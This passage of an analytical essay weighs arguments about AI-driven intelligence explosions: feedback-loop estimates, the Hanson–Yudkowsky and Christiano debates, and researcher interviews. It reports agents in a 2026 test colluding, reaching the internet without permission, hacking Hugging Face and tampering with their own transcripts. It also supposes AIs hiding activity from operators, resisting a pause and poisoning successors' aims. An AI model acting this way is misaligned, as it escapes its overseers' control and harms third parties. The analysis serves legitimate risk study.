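| AI without convergent motives | Ten doublings take 27 years, and the last takes 7 years | Ten doublings take 3.1 years, and the last takes 2 months |
| AI with convergent motives | Ten doublings take 13 years, and the last takes 3.6 years | Ten doublings take 1.6 years, and the last takes 1 month |

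Doubling the effort halves every time in the table, but it doesn't change whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. Below the threshold, an AI that badly wanted to improve itself would work harder, but each improvement would still be harder than the one before, and the AI couldn't add more effort once it was using all the company's chips. Even with convergent motives, an explosion therefore requires strong returns. Those returns are enough to cause one whatever the AI wants, provided that somebody keeps it working on the task.

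The bottom row may also overstate the speed of progress. If Salib is right that an AI would fear that its successor would not share its goals, an AI with convergent motives would slow the research, and a company would make faster progress with one that followed instructions.

### Companies as the driver

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the leading version of the argument in which companies run the loop. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), they also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, so some of them help run the companies whose research they are warning about. Davidson and Eth, who made Forethought's estimates, are also authors, so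 the paper is not a fully independent check on those estimates.

Their mechanism is the familiar loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce from tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers, a figure that Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all of OpenAI's capacity would go to research, including what now serves customers.

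This mechanism does not require the AI to have goals. Companies already intend to automate AI research, and Chan and colleagues expect them to manage it before most other work is automated. The work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, the companies have unmatched data on how they do it, and whoever automates it gains a large advantage over competitors. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would have good reason to use more chips for research without an AI persuading it to.

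Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast progress could become after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research, which give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. The pace of progress is ten times the original after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at present, nine doublings take

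4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This result is sensitive to its inputs. If the gap between λ and β were 0.2 instead of 0.39, reaching the tenfold pace would take more than two and a half years. If full automation made research four times as fast on the first day, reaching that pace would take about four months. The calculation also leaves out compute. With Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for compute, r would be below 1 and progress would slow down. The 17-month estimate therefore depends on the assumption that researchers can find ways around a shortage of experiments.

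Chan and colleagues are open about this. They call the evidence on compute mixed and say that more data is needed to settle the question. For the other obstacles they have even less to go on:

- **Data:** the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research may allow this too, but in fields such as biology the feedback is slower and more expensive.
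- **Tasks that resist automation:** a theoretical model shows that automation could outrun them if it were fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks they will be. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.
- **Slow processes:** companies can improve a finished model without repeating the months-long training run, but it is unclear how far that can go.

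The paper concludes that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. It says that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close. Olson's article says at one point that AI able to automate its own improvement "will" create an explosion, where the paper says "could", but the article later reports that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain.

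### What convergent motives could add

If companies would run the loop anyway, an AI's own motives matter mainly where the company runs short of something or decides to stop.

Compute is the most obvious resource that could run short. With an r of 0.7, each doubling of software takes the AI researchers about 35% longer than the last if they have the same chips. An AI could keep the pace steady by obtaining 35% more chips with every doubling, which after ten doublings would be nearly 20 times as many as it began with. But the company that owns the AI could also buy chips. If software doubled every six months, the company would need about 1.8 times as many each year, and the world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. An AI that seeks compute would therefore change the outcome only if it could get chips much faster than its owner could buy them.

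AIs have gained access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This is evidence that AIs will acquire a resource in pursuit of another goal, but not that they will seek compute to improve themselves, since their task was a cybersecurity test and they took information.

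Everything after that is more speculative. Chan and colleagues say that more capable systems "might" operate outside their developers' computers, in persistent networks that are hard to contain. Nobody has reported one that lasted. To speed up research, such a network would also need substantial compute compared with that of a company that can already run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Hacked computers scattered around the world would probably be more useful for running copies of an existing model than for training a better one, which usually takes thousands of specialised chips working closely together.

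An AI that sought its own improvement might also keep the loop going after people tried to stop it, but this requires a longer chain of assumptions. The AI has to prefer that the research continue, and Salib's argument gives it some reason not to. It has to evade the people trying to stop it, and the attempt to tamper with transcripts is a small piece of evidence for this. It also needs chips that those people don't control, and the loop has to stay above the threshold on those chips alone. A process that was just above the threshold with a whole company's resources could easily fall below it with fewer.

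Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI doing research for a company could "poison" the development of its successors. It might, for instance, train them to share its aims. It would not need to steal chips, because the company, believing itself in charge, would still be paying for the compute. This would affect the later systems' aims much more than how quickly they arrived, unless they went on to resist a pause.

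### One project or many firms

If the loop did accelerate, a single project might leave everyone else behind, or the whole industry might speed up together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", which he defined as a fast and local increase in capability (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and he expected the AI to end up far smarter than anything else around.

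The economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors considering a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

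Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, although it had seemed an ideal case for rapid self-improvement. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained the limited gains by arguing that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks, which lets other people copy the pioneers. Hanson thought this was the main reason the farming and industrial revolutions gave their pioneers much less of an advantage than the arrival of humans did.

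Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part. Engelbart's tools helped people but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He expected its progress to be flat below a certain threshold and explosive above it, with a jump when it came to understand AI theory as well as human researchers do. He also argued that the gains would tend to stay within one project, because AI projects were built so differently that one could seldom use another's improvements. An AI could therefore modify itself much more easily than it could sell the modification to somebody else.

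So far the history of AI looks more like Hanson's picture on this last point. Projects have been similar enough to copy one another. Judging by the papers that Chan and colleagues cite, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had published a method for training one in *Nature* a year later. They also cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Compute has also mattered much more than one would expect if a small team with a deep insight could win. A reader's comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* attributes about half of progress to compute even on the estimates most favourable to Yudkowsky. A comment is weak evidence, but Tadepalli gives a similar split for METR's time horizon, with 46% of the growth coming from software.

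Yudkowsky's view of generality was more accurate than Hanson's, since today's leading models are general. In Yudkowsky's summary, Hanson expected many specialised AIs that would each have good common sense in one field and would trade knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike ability at something like biology research that couldn't also learn many other jobs. Hanson had also expected software copies of human brains to come first, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster.

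But Yudkowsky said it would count against him to some degree if researchers, rather than the AI itself, raised its abilities fairly smoothly, perhaps to the level of an average person. That is a reasonable description of what has happened. AIs now do some of the work of AI research, and no jump of the kind he expected has followed. He could answer that no AI yet does the whole job. But a timescale of "weeks or hours" is harder to defend while a training run takes months.

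Hanson's factors could also change. A four-month lead isn't worth much at today's pace, but at ten times that pace it would equal more than three years of today's progress. A rival would also have little time to copy anything before it was out of date. Companies could make copying harder still by keeping their best models to themselves.

### Whether weaker versions give warning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revisited some of Hanson's arguments in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" and added new ones. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% at the time.

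He based this on economic incentives. If a company can raise the money for an AI that would take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much a few months earlier for a slightly worse one, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Weaker versions should therefore come first and already have changed the world by the time the strongest ones arrive.

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that an earlier version can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. His examples included chimpanzees and Chicago Pile-1, which was just short of critical about an hour before it went critical. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, but one that could hide everything might act at once. He also doubted that new technology would show up in economic statistics, because regulation and institutional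 inertia would keep people from using it. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from the same exchange, he says he expects world output to grow as usual until shortly before the end.

The two sides were closer on speed than this suggests. Christiano thought AI might double the speed of AI research, then double it again after six months, and again after another three. He gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Carl Shulman, who mostly agreed with him, expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year, but thought much economic value would "leak out" beforehand. So a person can accept the whole argument for a short interval and still expect plenty of warning.

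Shulman relied partly on data that AI Impacts had collected on sudden jumps in technology, of which nuclear weapons were an extreme case. Progress in software had been much smoother. He proposed testing the two views by looking for large kinks in the graphs of AI performance on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition. Such kinks would favour Yudkowsky's view if they came from one group's discovery and had a much bigger effect than advances like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his view, but he did not predict any within three years.

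Nothing since then clearly meets that test. The capability jump with Claude Mythos Preview comes closest, though more training compute was a likely cause. Reasoning models made the trend steeper, but several companies soon had them.

AI's effect on its own development has grown gradually, as Christiano expected. He predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would significantly speed up programming well before AI was dangerous. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and METR's November finding of a roughly twofold acceleration there is also consistent with his prediction. He also forecast that world output would double over four years before any explosion, and no such doubling has begun. If an explosion came in the next couple of years without one,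 his forecast about the economy would have been wrong, even though he was right about progress inside the laboratories.

This record is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's threshold, because he and Christiano would both expect AI to keep getting more useful below the threshold. Chan and colleagues think AI research is still below it.

### What researchers told interviewers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited, and they published the interviews in March 2026. The interviewees were seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

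Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating AI research. But 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 14 doubted the strength of the feedback loop without clearly dismissing it. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can produce any number of both.

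The clearest division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. People at the companies said they discussed the subject regularly, with encouragement from their leaders. One academic said that raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand, but the companies also attract believers and have investors to impress, so it isn't obvious whose judgement is better.

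Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That figure probably overstates how common the opinion is. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who agree to spend up to an hour on this subject are likely to think it important. The definition of an intelligence explosion that participants heard also mixed exponential growth with faster-than-exponential growth, so those who doubted an explosion may not all have been doubting the same thing. They answered just before October 2025, when METR says the acceleration at Anthropic began.

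One company researcher objected to treating self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day, because it already seemed to be happening gradually. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected more internal use.) If companies do keep these models internal, people outside could see a sudden jump at the end of months of steady acceleration inside them.
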